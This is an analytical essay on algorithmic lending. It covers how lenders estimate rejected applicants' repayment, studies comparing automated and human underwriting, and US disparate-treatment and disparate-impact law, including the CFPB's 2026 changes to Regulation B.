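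Some attempts to check rejections are circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025) took a scorecard trained on approved small businesses in Malaysia and applied it to 264 rejected applicants. The scorecard rated 97% of them high risk. The paper concludes from this that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk, although nobody had observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid.

The most reliable solution is to approve a random sample of the applicants a model would reject and see who repays. This can be expensive. In the earlier example, a lender charging 30% lost $185 on each $1,000 loan to applicants with a 45% risk of default. Approving 1,000 of them would cost the lender $185,000 and would usually let it estimate their default rate to within about 3 percentage points. If it split them into 20 equal groups to see which kinds of applicants were safer, each group's estimate would be accurate only to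 within about 14 points.

The lender would also have to wait to see whether the loans were repaid, and the economy might change in the meantime. About 450 of the borrowers would default on loans the lender had expected to lose money on, which would damage their credit records. The lender could reduce the cost by experimenting only with people just below its cutoff, but it would then learn little about people far below it.

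A cheaper method is reject inference, which estimates how rejected applicants would have repaid from the records of similar applicants who were accepted. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two assumptions that make such estimates valid. One is that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, acceptance was unrelated to whether they would repay. This assumption fails if a loan officer noticed something that isn't in the data.

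The other assumption is that every kind of applicant had some chance of being accepted. This fails in LendingClub's records, where 46% of the applications came from people with scores below 660, none of whom got a loan. A strict automatic cutoff breaks this assumption, and replacing it with human discretion would put the first one in doubt.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reexamines records from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications. Only 169 of the accepted borrowers defaulted. The paper concludes that the data cannot establish how the rejected applicants would have repaid. It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that repeatedly retraining a model with reject inference can raise its overall accuracy while its recall (the share of target cases it identifies) collapses.

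Researchers can sometimes use repayment of other debts instead. Blattner and Nelson judged rejected mortgage applicants by how they repaid other loans, such as car loans, after showing that defaults on those loans were closely related to mortgage defaults among approved applicants. The lender doesn't have to make any bad loans to use this method. But it leaves out people with no other debts, who are often the ones a lender knows least about, and it can't show whether applicants could have afforded the loan they were refused.

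### Machines compared with human underwriters

The best-designed comparison of human and automated lending decisions comes from a large US car-finance company. From 2013 it randomly assigned about two million loan applications to an automated system or to human underwriters, and about 140,000 became loans. Jansen and colleagues found that the automated system's loans were 10.2% more profitable, earning about 29% of the sum invested compared with 26.4% for the underwriters' loans. They also defaulted 6.8% less often, a difference of 1.6 percentage points.

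The machine's advantage over human underwriters was largest for borrowers with the lowest credit scores. Its profit was 4.1 percentage points higher in the lowest-scoring quarter of loans, compared with 1.9 points in the highest-scoring quarter. Many lenders had assumed that people with poor or complicated credit histories most needed a human underwriter.

This "machine" was much simpler than Upstart's model. According to Jansen and colleagues' online appendix, it was an equation that weighted the borrower's risk factors using a regression. The human underwriters used guidelines that sorted borrowers into a few risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The experiment therefore compares a formula with human judgment, and does not test whether machine learning beats an ordinary scorecard.

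Some of the machine's advantage came from consistency. The company restricted high-risk borrowers' loans above 125% of the car's value, and human underwriters tended to approve risky loans just below that limit. They were competing with other lenders for each loan and may have been too eager to win it. Among loans just under the limit, those underwritten by the machine had a default rate 8 percentage points lower after three years.

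The machine's loans also carried interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher, so its extra profit came from higher rates as well as fewer defaults. About 40% of the loans were still running when the study ended, so their profits are partly estimates. But the results were similar for the roughly 19,000 loans that had reached the end of their original term, on which the machine earned 2.5 points more.

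Random assignment doesn't solve the problem of missing outcomes here. The study compares loans the machine made with loans the underwriters made, so it can't show how many people the machine accepted whom an underwriter would have rejected, or whether those people repaid.

Researchers can come closer to answering that question when lending rules change, because they can observe the people who get loans as a result. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages made by private lenders, uses a scoring system that either accepts an application or refers it to a human underwriter. Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024) studied the agency's shift to algorithmic underwriting for borrowers with low credit scores and high debt-to-income ratios. According to *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025), they found that automation gave more high-risk borrowers credit without making default more likely.

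Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, reports a similar result for another major automated mortgage system. Because of poor data, the system had restricted how its algorithm could evaluate some applicants. When it dropped the restrictions, more people got mortgages and risk did not noticeably increase.

These two studies are encouraging because they cover people who had faced extra obstacles. But their results may not carry over to unsecured loans. A mortgage lender has the house as collateral, and federal insurance covers much of the lender's loss if the borrower defaults. A default rate that is acceptable on an insured mortgage could make a personal loan unprofitable.

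### When economic conditions change

Default rates can change sharply within a few years. Among the Fannie Mae mortgages analyzed in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026), 1.3% of those made in 2004 defaulted within two years, compared with 9.8% for 2007 and 0.4% for 2010. A lender that set its 2007 prices using the 2004 default rate would have expected less than a seventh of the defaults it got.

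Much smaller changes can eliminate the profit on loans to low-score borrowers. The lender in the earlier example, which charged 30% interest, broke even at a default rate of 24.4%. Suppose it lent to people with a predicted default risk of 15%, and defaults then rose by two-thirds. The default rate would be 25%, and the lender would lose money even if its model had ranked every applicant correctly.

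Standard scores have this problem too. Prosperity Now, a nonprofit, analyzed about 44.7 million mortgages and found that the leading scores ranked borrowers consistently, but borrowers' performance under stress differed from score to score. Albanesi and Vamossy found that even the score's ranking became noticeably less accurate during the crisis of 2007 to 2009. Their own model's accuracy stayed stable, but they retrained it every quarter.

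Government support makes the newer lenders' results during the pandemic hard to interpret. Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein (2023), in *Did Fintech Loans Default More During the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, tracked how LendingClub loans made between 2014 and 2019 performed in 2020 and 2021. The company's risk grades continued to predict default better than traditional measures. But stimulus payments and payment relief helped many borrowers avoid default, and the delinquency rate on consumer loans at US banks fell from 2.46% in early 2020 to 1.69% a year later.

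Khoei reached a less favorable conclusion about automation after studying about 180,000 new-car loans that the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen made between 2018 and 2022. At each company, the chance that software would approve a loan without human review jumped at certain credit scores between 660 and 720. Borrowers just above and just below those scores were otherwise similar, so Khoei compared them to isolate the effect of automation.

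Before the pandemic, automated and human-approved loans performed about equally well. After it began, automated loans became 9.1 percentage points more likely to default within two years than human-approved ones. The direction of this result is more believable than its size, which is hard to take literally because only 1.4% of all the loans in the sample defaulted within two years. Crossing one of the cutoffs changed how the lender made its decision for only about 8% of borrowers, so the method estimates the effect on them by scaling up a small difference in defaults.

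According to Khoei, human underwriters adjusted to the pandemic faster than automated systems did. They made smaller and shorter loans, gave less weight to credit scores that payment relief had inflated, and anticipated layoffs in the hardest-hit industries.

None of the cutoffs was in the subprime range, so this comparison provides little evidence about low-score borrowers. Khoei also compared fully automated car lenders with those that still used some human underwriters. Defaults rose more at the automated lenders, mainly among borrowers with below-median incomes and credit scores. The average score in this larger sample was 747, so many people in the lower half were not subprime either, and the two groups of lenders may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that the advantage Jansen and colleagues found for machines on risky loans may depend on the future resembling the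 past.

Upstart's difficulties came later, when the government support ended. In March 2022 an analyst at Wedbush Securities warned that loans Upstart had arranged in 2021 were going bad faster than those from the previous three years (S&P Global, 2022). Upstart's chief executive replied in August that the model was still separating good borrowers from bad ones. His *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* (Girouard, 2022) presented default rates for almost two million loans. Within each range of credit scores, defaults rose steadily with Upstart's risk grade, while people with the same grade defaulted at similar rates whatever their credit score.

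Girouard blamed the higher defaults on the end of the stimulus, which had affected most lenders, and said that no model could reliably predict such events. Upstart expected investors to beat their target returns on 12 quarterly batches of loans and miss them on five. But some lenders and investors cut back or stopped funding new loans, and the company forecast a 25% drop in revenue from one quarter to the next. These are the company's own figures, and some of the returns were forecasts for loans still being repaid.

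Upstart has since tried to make its model respond faster to the economy, which creates the opposite risk of reacting to false warning signs. When the model became more cautious in the third quarter of 2025, the share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals*. An Upstart executive attributed this partly to real volatility and partly to the model's design and "sampling variance". One analyst found the explanation confusing and "in contrast to the overall market". If the warning signs were false, Upstart turned away people who would have repaid, and it cannot find out how many.

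## Disparate treatment and disparate impact in lending

A lender can find more reliable borrowers, price their loans profitably and still break discrimination law. It can be liable for how it made its decision (disparate treatment) or for the results (disparate impact). A neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group passes the disparate-impact test if the lender can justify it and could not have met its need with less harm.

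Suppose a lender rejects everyone who scores below 660, which excludes 50% of its Black applicants and 25% of its white applicants. That could be disparate impact, but it is not disparate treatment, because the same rule applies to everyone. If the lender set the cutoff at 660 for Black applicants and 640 for white applicants, that would be disparate treatment. The lender could not defend the two cutoffs by showing that they predicted default more accurately than one.

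### Forbidden inputs

A lender can engage in disparate treatment without hostility toward any group. For example, a lender that charged women less because it correctly believed that they repaid more reliably would still be treating applicants differently because of their sex.

The simplest way for a lender to commit disparate treatment with a model is to give it a forbidden input. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender may not consider race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, with narrow exceptions (CFPB, current text of *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*). The lender also may not use statistics about which kinds of people are likely to have children, or discount income because it comes from a part-time job or a pension.

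The rules on age are looser. A statistically sound scoring system may use age to predict default, as long as it does not penalize applicants for being 62 or older. For example, a system that gives 20 points to applicants in their forties may give fewer to applicants in their twenties, but it must give at least 20 to a 70-year-old. A lender may also consider immigration status, which can affect its ability to collect the debt.

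Lenders rarely admit to discriminating, so courts accept indirect proof. *A.B. & S. Auto Service, Inc. v. South Shore Bank of Chicago* (Williams, 1997) describes a method taken from employment cases. The applicant shows that she belongs to a protected group, was qualified and was rejected, and that the lender kept approving people with similar qualifications. The lender must then give a nondiscriminatory reason for the rejection, and she can still win by showing that it is a pretext.

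Disparate treatment also includes targeting a protected group for worse loans, which is called reverse redlining. It was at issue in *Saint-Jean v. Emigrant*, a New York mortgage case. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), evidence of reverse redlining can include where a lender advertises and opens storefronts.

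### Special purpose credit programs

Congress made an exception to the ban on certain inputs for special purpose credit programs. In these programs, a lender may reserve loans for an economically disadvantaged class of people or to meet a special social need, and may ask about a characteristic that it would otherwise have to ignore. A law can authorize the program, or a nonprofit or for-profit organization can run it. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) quotes the legislators who approved the for-profit version in 1976. They had in mind consumers who would otherwise "effectively be denied credit".

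A for-profit lender that offers a special purpose credit program needs a written plan with evidence that the program will benefit people who would otherwise not get credit. The evidence can come from the lender's own research or from government reports. The plan must also give an end date or a date for reviewing whether the need still exists. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.8* gives the example of a program to help the elderly save energy, for which the lender has to ask applicants their age. The lender cannot discriminate among eligible people on other grounds, so this program could not favor elderly men over elderly women. Since July 2026, for-profit lenders have not been allowed to use race, color, national origin or sex to define who is eligible.

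A lender does not need this exception to lower its minimum score for everyone or to design a loan for people who are new to credit. Neither a low score nor a short credit history is a protected characteristic.

### Proxies

A rejected Black applicant would usually try to prove disparate treatment by pointing to a white applicant with the same file whom the lender approved. She will not find one if the lender relied on a model that does not use race, because the model gives applicants with identical files the same answer. She has to argue instead that one of the inputs is a proxy for race.

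A better test of whether an input is a proxy for a protected characteristic is whether it would still predict default if the lender knew that characteristic. Correlation alone is not enough, because nearly every useful input is correlated with race, sex or age to some degree.

Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants from group A and group B, and that 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the eastern ZIP codes of a city. Suppose also that 20% of group A and 10% of group B default, wherever they live. The lender doesn't know who belongs to which group, but its records show a default rate of 18% in the east and 12% in the west. A model fitted to those records will rate eastern applicants as riskier. The ZIP code is purely a proxy for group here, and a model that included each person's group would give it no weight. The proxy also misleads the lender about individuals, because a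 group B member in the east gets a predicted risk of 18% although her group's default rate is 10%.

Now suppose that 18% of people in the east and 12% of people in the west default, whichever group they belong to, perhaps because a large employer in the east has closed. The lender can now learn something about risk from the ZIP code that it could not learn from group membership. Group A still has a higher average predicted risk, 16.8% compared with 13.2%, because more of its members live in the east.

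The lender's records look the same in both cases. The lender would need to know its applicants' race to tell the cases apart, and the law generally bars lenders from asking about race except on home loans.

A model that excludes race still gives weight to whatever is correlated with both race and default. If the lender deletes the ZIP code, the weight moves to the next-best substitutes, such as the location of an applicant's bank branch or the stores where she shops. A few ordinary facts can be enough to estimate a borrower's race or sex. To check for bias, the online lender that Coots and colleagues audited estimated its borrowers' race from their surnames and locations, and their sex from their first names. A model with thousands of inputs can pick up much of the same information without anyone intending it.

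The resulting errors can hurt one disadvantaged group and favor another. Coots and colleagues built a model that excluded race and sex. It overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Adding race and sex would have corrected the errors, but it would have been disparate treatment.

ZIP codes, colleges and first names are harder to judge than the example suggests. A ZIP code can reflect local jobs and house prices, but residential segregation also makes it a strong indicator of race. In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil*, which Williams discusses, Amoco gave low ratings to Atlanta ZIP codes where customers had often paid late. The applicant showed that rejection rates rose with the nonwhite share of a ZIP code's population, but she lost because she had not shown that Amoco's applicants resembled the general population of those areas.

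The college someone attended may predict earnings, and therefore repayment. But some colleges enroll mainly women, Black students or members of one religion. The lender should check whether the college still predicts default among people of the same race and sex who have similar incomes and degrees. If it doesn't, the college is probably a proxy for race or sex. If it does, the lender has a better case for using it, but could still face a disparate-impact claim.

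A first name is the hardest of the three to defend. A name has no obvious effect on someone's ability to repay, so if names predict default, the most likely reason is that they indicate sex, ethnicity or age. A lender that wanted only the applicant's age, which it may lawfully use, could get it from a date of birth.

Under the CFPB's current official comment on Regulation B, even a clear proxy is unlawful only if someone designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. For a model, the relevant intent is that of the people who built and approved it. A lender that used first names to screen out an ethnic group would be liable, but one whose software kept whichever of thousands of inputs predicted default would have a strong defense, even if some of those inputs were pure proxies. A disparate-impact claim can succeed in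 the second case because it does not require intent.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

The idea of disparate impact comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs it had previously given only to white workers. Both requirements disqualified Black applicants at a much higher rate than white applicants, and the company could not show that either was related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination, covered a practice's consequences as well as its motive. *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) added that even if a test was related to job performance, workers could win by showing that another test would serve the employer's purpose without the same racial effect.

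A 1976 Senate report recommended both cases as guides to applying the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B provided for disparate-impact claims from 1977 until the CFPB's 2026 rule removed that provision. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows such claims, but it held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act does.

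The claimant must first identify a specific practice and show that it causes a disparity. In *A.B. & S. Auto*, a bank refused a $230,000 business loan to the Black owner of a car-repair shop, partly because of his criminal record. The owner did not meet this requirement. He relied on national arrest rates by race and on an expert who could not name a study of how arrest records affect lending. The court held that these figures did not show how many otherwise qualified Black applicants the practice excluded. Williams acknowledged that this is difficult for claimants, because lenders may not ask applicants their race and so do not have such figures.

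In *Miller v. Countrywide*, Black homeowners challenged a mortgage lender that calculated a base interest rate from objective measures of risk and then let its sales staff and brokers add charges at their discretion. Gertner's *Memorandum and Order re Motion to Dismiss* (2008) rejected Countrywide's argument that letting staff negotiate was not a policy, because the company had authorized the markups and published the permitted charges. In *Chavers v. Option One Mortgage Corporation* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois also let borrowers challenge a lender's discretionary charges. The Justice Department supported borrowers in a similar case against Nissan's finance company.

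*Inclusive Communities* made causation central to this step. A nonprofit argued that Texas had awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held that a statistical disparity was not enough and that the claimant had to point to a policy that caused it. Otherwise, defendants might be liable for disparities they had not created, or might adopt racial quotas to protect themselves. A lower court later dismissed the case because the nonprofit had not identified such a policy.

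This requirement may be hard to meet when a credit model has thousands of interacting inputs, because the gap may not come from any single input. Title VII lets workers challenge a whole selection process if its parts cannot be separated. Lending law has no equivalent provision, and Gertner noted that the Supreme Court's older, stricter approach still applied outside Title VII. A claimant would do better to challenge a distinct practice, such as a minimum score or a markup formula.

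If the claimant succeeds at the first step, the lender must show a business justification. The official comment on Regulation B that the CFPB withdrew in 2026 required a "legitimate business need". It gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft line of credit. This requirement might exclude more women and minority applicants, but would probably be lawful if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

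The claimant can still win at the third step by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the lender's need. For a credit model, this often means searching for another version that is about as accurate but has a smaller disparity.

### The adverse impact ratio

The usual first measure of a disparity is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If a lender approves 42% of one group and 60% of the comparison group, the ratio is 0.70.

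Under guidelines that federal agencies issued for employers in 1978, a selection rate for one group that is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on very few people. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four Supreme Court justices observed that courts had treated the four-fifths rule as only a rule of thumb.

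Neither the Equal Credit Opportunity Act nor the Fair Housing Act contains the four-fifths rule, which flags a disparity when one group's approval rate is less than 80% of another's. Lenders use the rule as a warning sign, but falling on either side of 0.8 does not decide a case. The ratio can also make a large disparity look small when approval rates are high. If a lender approves 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.84, although the lender rejects the second group four times as often.

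Coots and colleagues also point out that a low ratio may reflect only differences in creditworthiness. The ratio is therefore useful at the first step of a claim, but it does not show whether the lender can justify the gap.

### When the approval gap narrows and a price gap opens

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to a lender for $1,000 loans. The lender calculates that lending to people just below its credit-score cutoff would be profitable at higher interest rates, so it lowers the cutoff.

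| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved under the old cutoff | 600 | 420 | 0.70 |
| Approved under the new cutoff | 650 | 520 | 0.80 |
| Rate paid by those above the old cutoff | 18% | 18% | |
| Rate paid by the added borrowers | 30% | 36% | |
| Average rate after the change | 18.9% | 21.5% | |

The lender now just meets the four-fifths rule, and 100 more people from group 2 have loans. But the two groups used to pay the same average rate, and group 2 now pays about 2.5 percentage points more.

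Group 2 applicants whom the lender still rejects could challenge the new cutoff. The remaining gap of 13 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance, and a ratio of 0.80 does not protect the lender. But the lender would reply that loans below the new cutoff lose money, and the claimants would need to find an alternative that served the lender equally well.

Applicants the lender rejected under the old cutoff might have a stronger claim. By changing its policy, the lender has shown that another cutoff produced a smaller disparity and more profit. It would have to explain why that option was not available earlier, perhaps because the lender's costs have since fallen.

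The added borrowers in group 2 could challenge their price, and the lender probably couldn't defend it just by pointing to the narrower approval gap. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), an employer used a test that disproportionately excluded Black workers, then promoted enough of those who passed to even out the final numbers. The Supreme Court held that the balanced final numbers were not a defense. *Teal* was an employment case, but the same reasoning could apply to a lender that approves more people and then overcharges them.

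The claimants should compare the 36% rate with the 30% rate that the added borrowers in group 1 pay, rather than rely on the overall averages. The averages partly reflect group 2's larger number of new borrowers, all of whom pay more than existing ones. Claimants should also be careful about the remedy they ask for, because restoring the old cutoff would close the price gap by taking credit away from 150 people.

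Whether the price claim succeeds will depend on why the added borrowers in group 2 pay more. Suppose the lender has costs of 8% and recovers 40% of the principal on defaulted loans. If the added borrowers in group 1 have a 20% risk of default, the lender expects to earn $40 a loan from them at 30% interest. If those in group 2 have a 25% risk, the lender expects to lose $5 a loan at 30% and earn $40 a loan at 36%. The higher price then reflects higher risk, which courts accept as a justification.

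But if the added borrowers in group 2 also have a 20% risk of default, the lender earns $88 from each of them and $40 from each added borrower in group 1. Risk does not explain the extra $48, and the lender can defend it only by arguing that higher profit is itself a business justification.

### Whether profit is a business justification

According to Coots and colleagues, creditworthiness is the only business objective that courts have accepted as justifying a disparity in lending. The three cases they cite contain language that supports this view, but none squarely decided the question. Ritter's *Do We Still Need the Equal Credit Opportunity Act?* (2012) describes a stricter test, under which the practice must be related to creditworthiness and also serve a legitimate and necessary business objective.

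In *A.B. & S. Auto*, Williams wrote that a lender must show that its practice has a "manifest relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness, meaning that the practice makes the lender's predictions more accurate. But the repair-shop owner had already failed at the first step, so the bank would have won anyway. Williams also accepted a second justification, that the federal program guaranteeing the loan required the bank to consider criminal records. Complying with a program's rules differs from predicting repayment, so even this case does not treat creditworthiness as the only possible defense.

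In *Lewis v. ACB Business Services* (1998), a federal appeals court wrote that the Act was meant to prohibit only credit decisions based on "characteristics unrelated to creditworthiness". American Express had sued Lewis over an unpaid debt of more than $14,000, and he argued that the suit was retaliation for his own lawsuit against its collection agency. The court was explaining why a lender may collect what it is owed, and the case did not involve disparate impact or loan pricing, so the remark is weak evidence of what the court would have said about profit.

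*Miller v. Countrywide* is the most relevant of the three. Countrywide argued that the borrowers were objecting to its selling loans for whatever people would pay. Judge Gertner called this "market forces" argument "troubling", since Congress had passed the discrimination statutes because the market had not corrected itself. She added that markets had traditionally rewarded businesses for catering to customers' racial and gender stereotypes. But she was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so she had to assume that the borrowers' allegations were true. Countrywide was also using the argument to deny having a specific policy, not to justify one. The borrowers later failed to get permission to sue as a class in *In re Countrywide Financial Mortgage Lending Practices Litigation*.

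The Justice Department has also taken a narrow view of what counts as a justification. In a 1994 case against Blackpipe State Bank, the bank had refused secured loans when the collateral was on an American Indian reservation (cited in the National Consumer Law Center's *Examples of Discrimination*, 2025). The department argued that wanting to avoid tribal courts did not justify the refusal, although a lender might well expect collecting there to cost more. The bank settled, so no court ruled on the point.

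The argument for a wider defense starts with the *Policy Statement on Discrimination in Lending* (1994), in which the federal agencies that then enforced lending law listed cost and profitability among the factors that could be relevant to a business justification. The Supreme Court wrote in *Inclusive Communities* that disparate-impact liability must leave room for "practical business choices and profit-related decisions". The old comment on Regulation B also referred to a legitimate business need, a broader phrase than creditworthiness.

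A defense limited to creditworthiness would also ignore costs unrelated to default, such as the fixed costs that make small loans hard to profit from. A lender could not justify a minimum loan size under such a defense, because people who want small loans are not necessarily worse risks. But a minimum can exclude many minority applicants. In *Saldana v. Citibank*, the applicant alleged that the bank would not make renovation loans of less than $100,000, and that few Black residents of the area had the income or wealth to qualify. A court that considered costs could ask whether smaller loans lost money.

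This argument is persuasive for costs, but much less so for profit in general. If the lender's legitimate need is to earn as much as possible, the third step of the claim becomes almost meaningless, because claimants could win only by finding a fairer practice that earned at least as much. The 1994 statement does not go that far, since a factor can be relevant without being sufficient. Nor does *Inclusive Communities*, which kept the third step. These sources probably allow a lender to recover the real costs of a loan, including costs unrelated to default, but not to justify a disparity just by showing that it was profitable.

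### Pricing by willingness to pay

Some of the most profitable pricing depends on the interest rate a borrower will accept, rather than on what her loan costs the lender. A lender can train a second model to predict whether each applicant will take an offer at a given rate. People with few other offers will accept higher rates, and some of them have few offers because they live in areas with few banks. Suppose this is why the added borrowers in group 2 pay 36% while those in group 1 pay 30%, even though both have the same 20% risk of default.

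If creditworthiness is the only defense, the lender loses at the second step, because the extra $48 a loan is unrelated to risk. Coots and colleagues expect courts to apply this rule to algorithms but note that no court has done so yet.

One of Gertner's objections in *Miller v. Countrywide* was that the charges were "untethered from an objective assessment of creditworthiness", which is equally true of a formula based on willingness to pay. A lender might try to distinguish the case by arguing that an algorithm applies the same formula to everyone, whereas Countrywide's staff could let their biases affect each markup. That difference is real, but it doesn't answer this objection.

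Under the wider defense, the result depends on how a court defines the lender's need. If the need is to lend profitably, charging both groups 30% is a less discriminatory alternative, since each loan would still earn $40. If the need is to earn the maximum, the lender wins. The lender's best argument would be that group 2 costs more to find and serve. If the 100 added borrowers in that group cost another $6,000, lending to them at 30% would lose $2,000 overall, while lending at 36% would earn $2,800. The lender could then justify charging group 2 more than 30%, but not 36%, because about 32.5% would cover the extra cost.

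Claimants may also be able to use consumer-protection law. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) uses a simulated lending market to compare disparate impact with the federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, and argues that the two are distinct. Unfairness depends partly on whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the harm and whether the benefits outweigh it. A borrower who paid 36% because she could not find a cheaper loan might therefore have a claim without having to show that creditworthiness is a lender's only defense.

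## Where disparate impact in lending is still unlawful

As of December 2026, a borrower's right to challenge a disparate impact depends mainly on what the loan is for and which state she lives in. The Fair Housing Act still allows these claims over home loans nationwide. For most other loans, the federal claim falls under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the CFPB now says covers only disparate treatment. Courts don't have to agree, but a borrower who sues under the Act must persuade a judge that the CFPB is wrong. State law may give her another claim.

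| Type of loan | Law that may cover disparate impact | Who is likely to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to buy, repair or improve a home, or secured by one | Fair Housing Act | Borrowers and fair-housing groups |
| Car, card, personal, student and business loans | Equal Credit Opportunity Act (disputed) | Borrowers |
| Either kind, in some states | State discrimination or consumer-protection law | State attorneys general and agencies, and sometimes borrowers |

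The line between the first two rows can be arbitrary. If the applicant with a credit score of 590 wants her $5,000 to repair her roof, the Fair Housing Act applies because, as the National Consumer Law Center explains, it covers loans to improve or maintain a home as well as loans to buy one. If she wants to repair her car, that Act does not apply, even if the lender would reject her using the same model and cutoff.

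The two statutes also protect different groups. The Fair Housing Act covers race, color, religion, national origin, sex, disability and families with children. Of the two, only the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers age, marital status and income from public assistance. A mortgage model that rejected too many older applicants would therefore raise the disputed question even though the loan was for a home.

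### What the CFPB changed in 2026

The CFPB's rule of April 22, 2026 took effect on July 21. The agency had received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, mostly from individuals. A majority opposed it, but the CFPB adopted it unchanged.

Section 1002.6(a) of Regulation B used to say that the Act's legislative history indicated Congress intended an "effects test" (an older name for disparate impact) like the one in *Griggs* and *Albemarle*. The section now says the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The CFPB also replaced the official comment on the test, and the new comment prohibits neutral criteria only when they are intentional proxies.

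The CFPB declined to give two clarifications that lenders' groups requested. The groups asked it to say that a statistical gap alone cannot prove disparate treatment, and it replied that courts were better placed to decide. They also asked it to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own results. The CFPB said that guidance on this would be too detailed for a regulation, and that it had no authority to explain how to comply with other discrimination laws. The rule does not forbid these estimates, and lenders still need them to look for disparities that would violate the Fair Housing Act or state law.

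The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs run by for-profit lenders. It bans them from using race, color, national origin or sex as conditions of eligibility. These programs could previously serve people who would probably be refused credit or get it on worse terms, but now they can serve only people who would otherwise get no credit. A program that only offers a lower interest rate therefore no longer qualifies.

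A for-profit lender may still use another protected characteristic, such as age, but only with evidence that each participant would otherwise be refused credit because of it, which comes close to asking the lender to document its own discrimination. The National Consumer Law Center says the requirements are so onerous that such programs are "functionally unavailable". According to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*, the CFPB is also withdrawing a 2020 advisory that explained how to set them up. The new restrictions do not apply to nonprofit programs or those authorized by law.

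A third change narrows the rule against discouraging people from applying for credit because of a protected characteristic. The CFPB now applies the rule only to words and images, and states that encouraging one group to apply does not discourage others who were not meant to see the message. A lender that uses software to choose who sees its advertisements therefore faces less legal risk under Regulation B, although deliberately excluding a group could still break other laws.

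The CFPB's rule does not cover most car dealers, because Congress left the Federal Reserve Board in charge of their credit-discrimination regulations. Car-finance companies that buy loans from dealers are generally not exempt. A dealer and a finance company involved in the same subprime car loan can therefore be subject to different regulations under the same statute.

### Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers effects

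The Act forbids lenders to "discriminate against any applicant" in any aspect of a credit transaction "on the basis of" race, sex and other protected characteristics. The CFPB argues that this wording refers to a lender's reasons. Other statutes also refer to results. Title VII, for example, covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home.

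The Supreme Court has given great weight to whether a statute refers to effects. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), an employment case about age discrimination, a plurality of the justices found that one provision allowed disparate-impact claims because it referred to adverse effects on workers, but that a neighboring provision, which simply banned discrimination, did not. The CFPB considers the Equal Credit Opportunity Act more like the second provision.

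Opponents of the rule reply that the Court in *Griggs* described barriers that discriminate "on the basis of" race. Congress used the same phrase in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act three years later, so the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) calls it effects-based language. But the statute in *Griggs* used "because of", and the CFPB points out that the Court used the two phrases interchangeably. This answers the opponents' argument well, but it also means that "on the basis of" does little to help the CFPB. The remaining question is whether a statute needs separate words about effects.

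*Inclusive Communities* suggests that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act may allow disparate-impact claims even though it has no wording about effects. In that case, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims under both its section on sales and rentals and its section on home lending, 805(a). The sales and rentals section contains the words "otherwise make unavailable", but 805(a) does not. It forbids discrimination in making loans available, or in their terms, "because of" race and other characteristics. Opponents of excluding disparate-impact claims from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act can therefore argue that 805(a) contains a similar ban and covers disparate impact without any wording about effects.

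The CFPB responds that the Court barely explained this part of its decision. The Court cited *Board of Education v. Harris* (1979), which concerned a school-funding law where a closely connected clause referred to results. The Court also relied on an exemption in section 805 that lets property appraisers consider factors other than race and other protected characteristics. That exemption would be pointless if the section prohibited only intentional discrimination. The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no comparable clause. Its exemptions, such as the one that lets scoring systems consider age, permit conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment.

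This distinction is real, but the CFPB acknowledges in a footnote that Congress added the appraiser exemption well after it first enacted section 805. The exemption is therefore evidence of how a later Congress understood an earlier text, and the CFPB gives little weight to similar evidence about the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB could fairly reply that the exemption is at least part of a statute, while its opponents rely partly on bills that failed.

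Opponents also argue that some violations must be unintentional, because the Act's section on punitive damages requires courts to consider how far a violation was "intentional". The CFPB says that the word may refer to degrees of intent, such as deliberate versus reckless conduct. A simpler explanation is that a lender can break the Act by mistake, for example by failing to send a required notice, so the word has a purpose whether or not the Act covers disparate impact.

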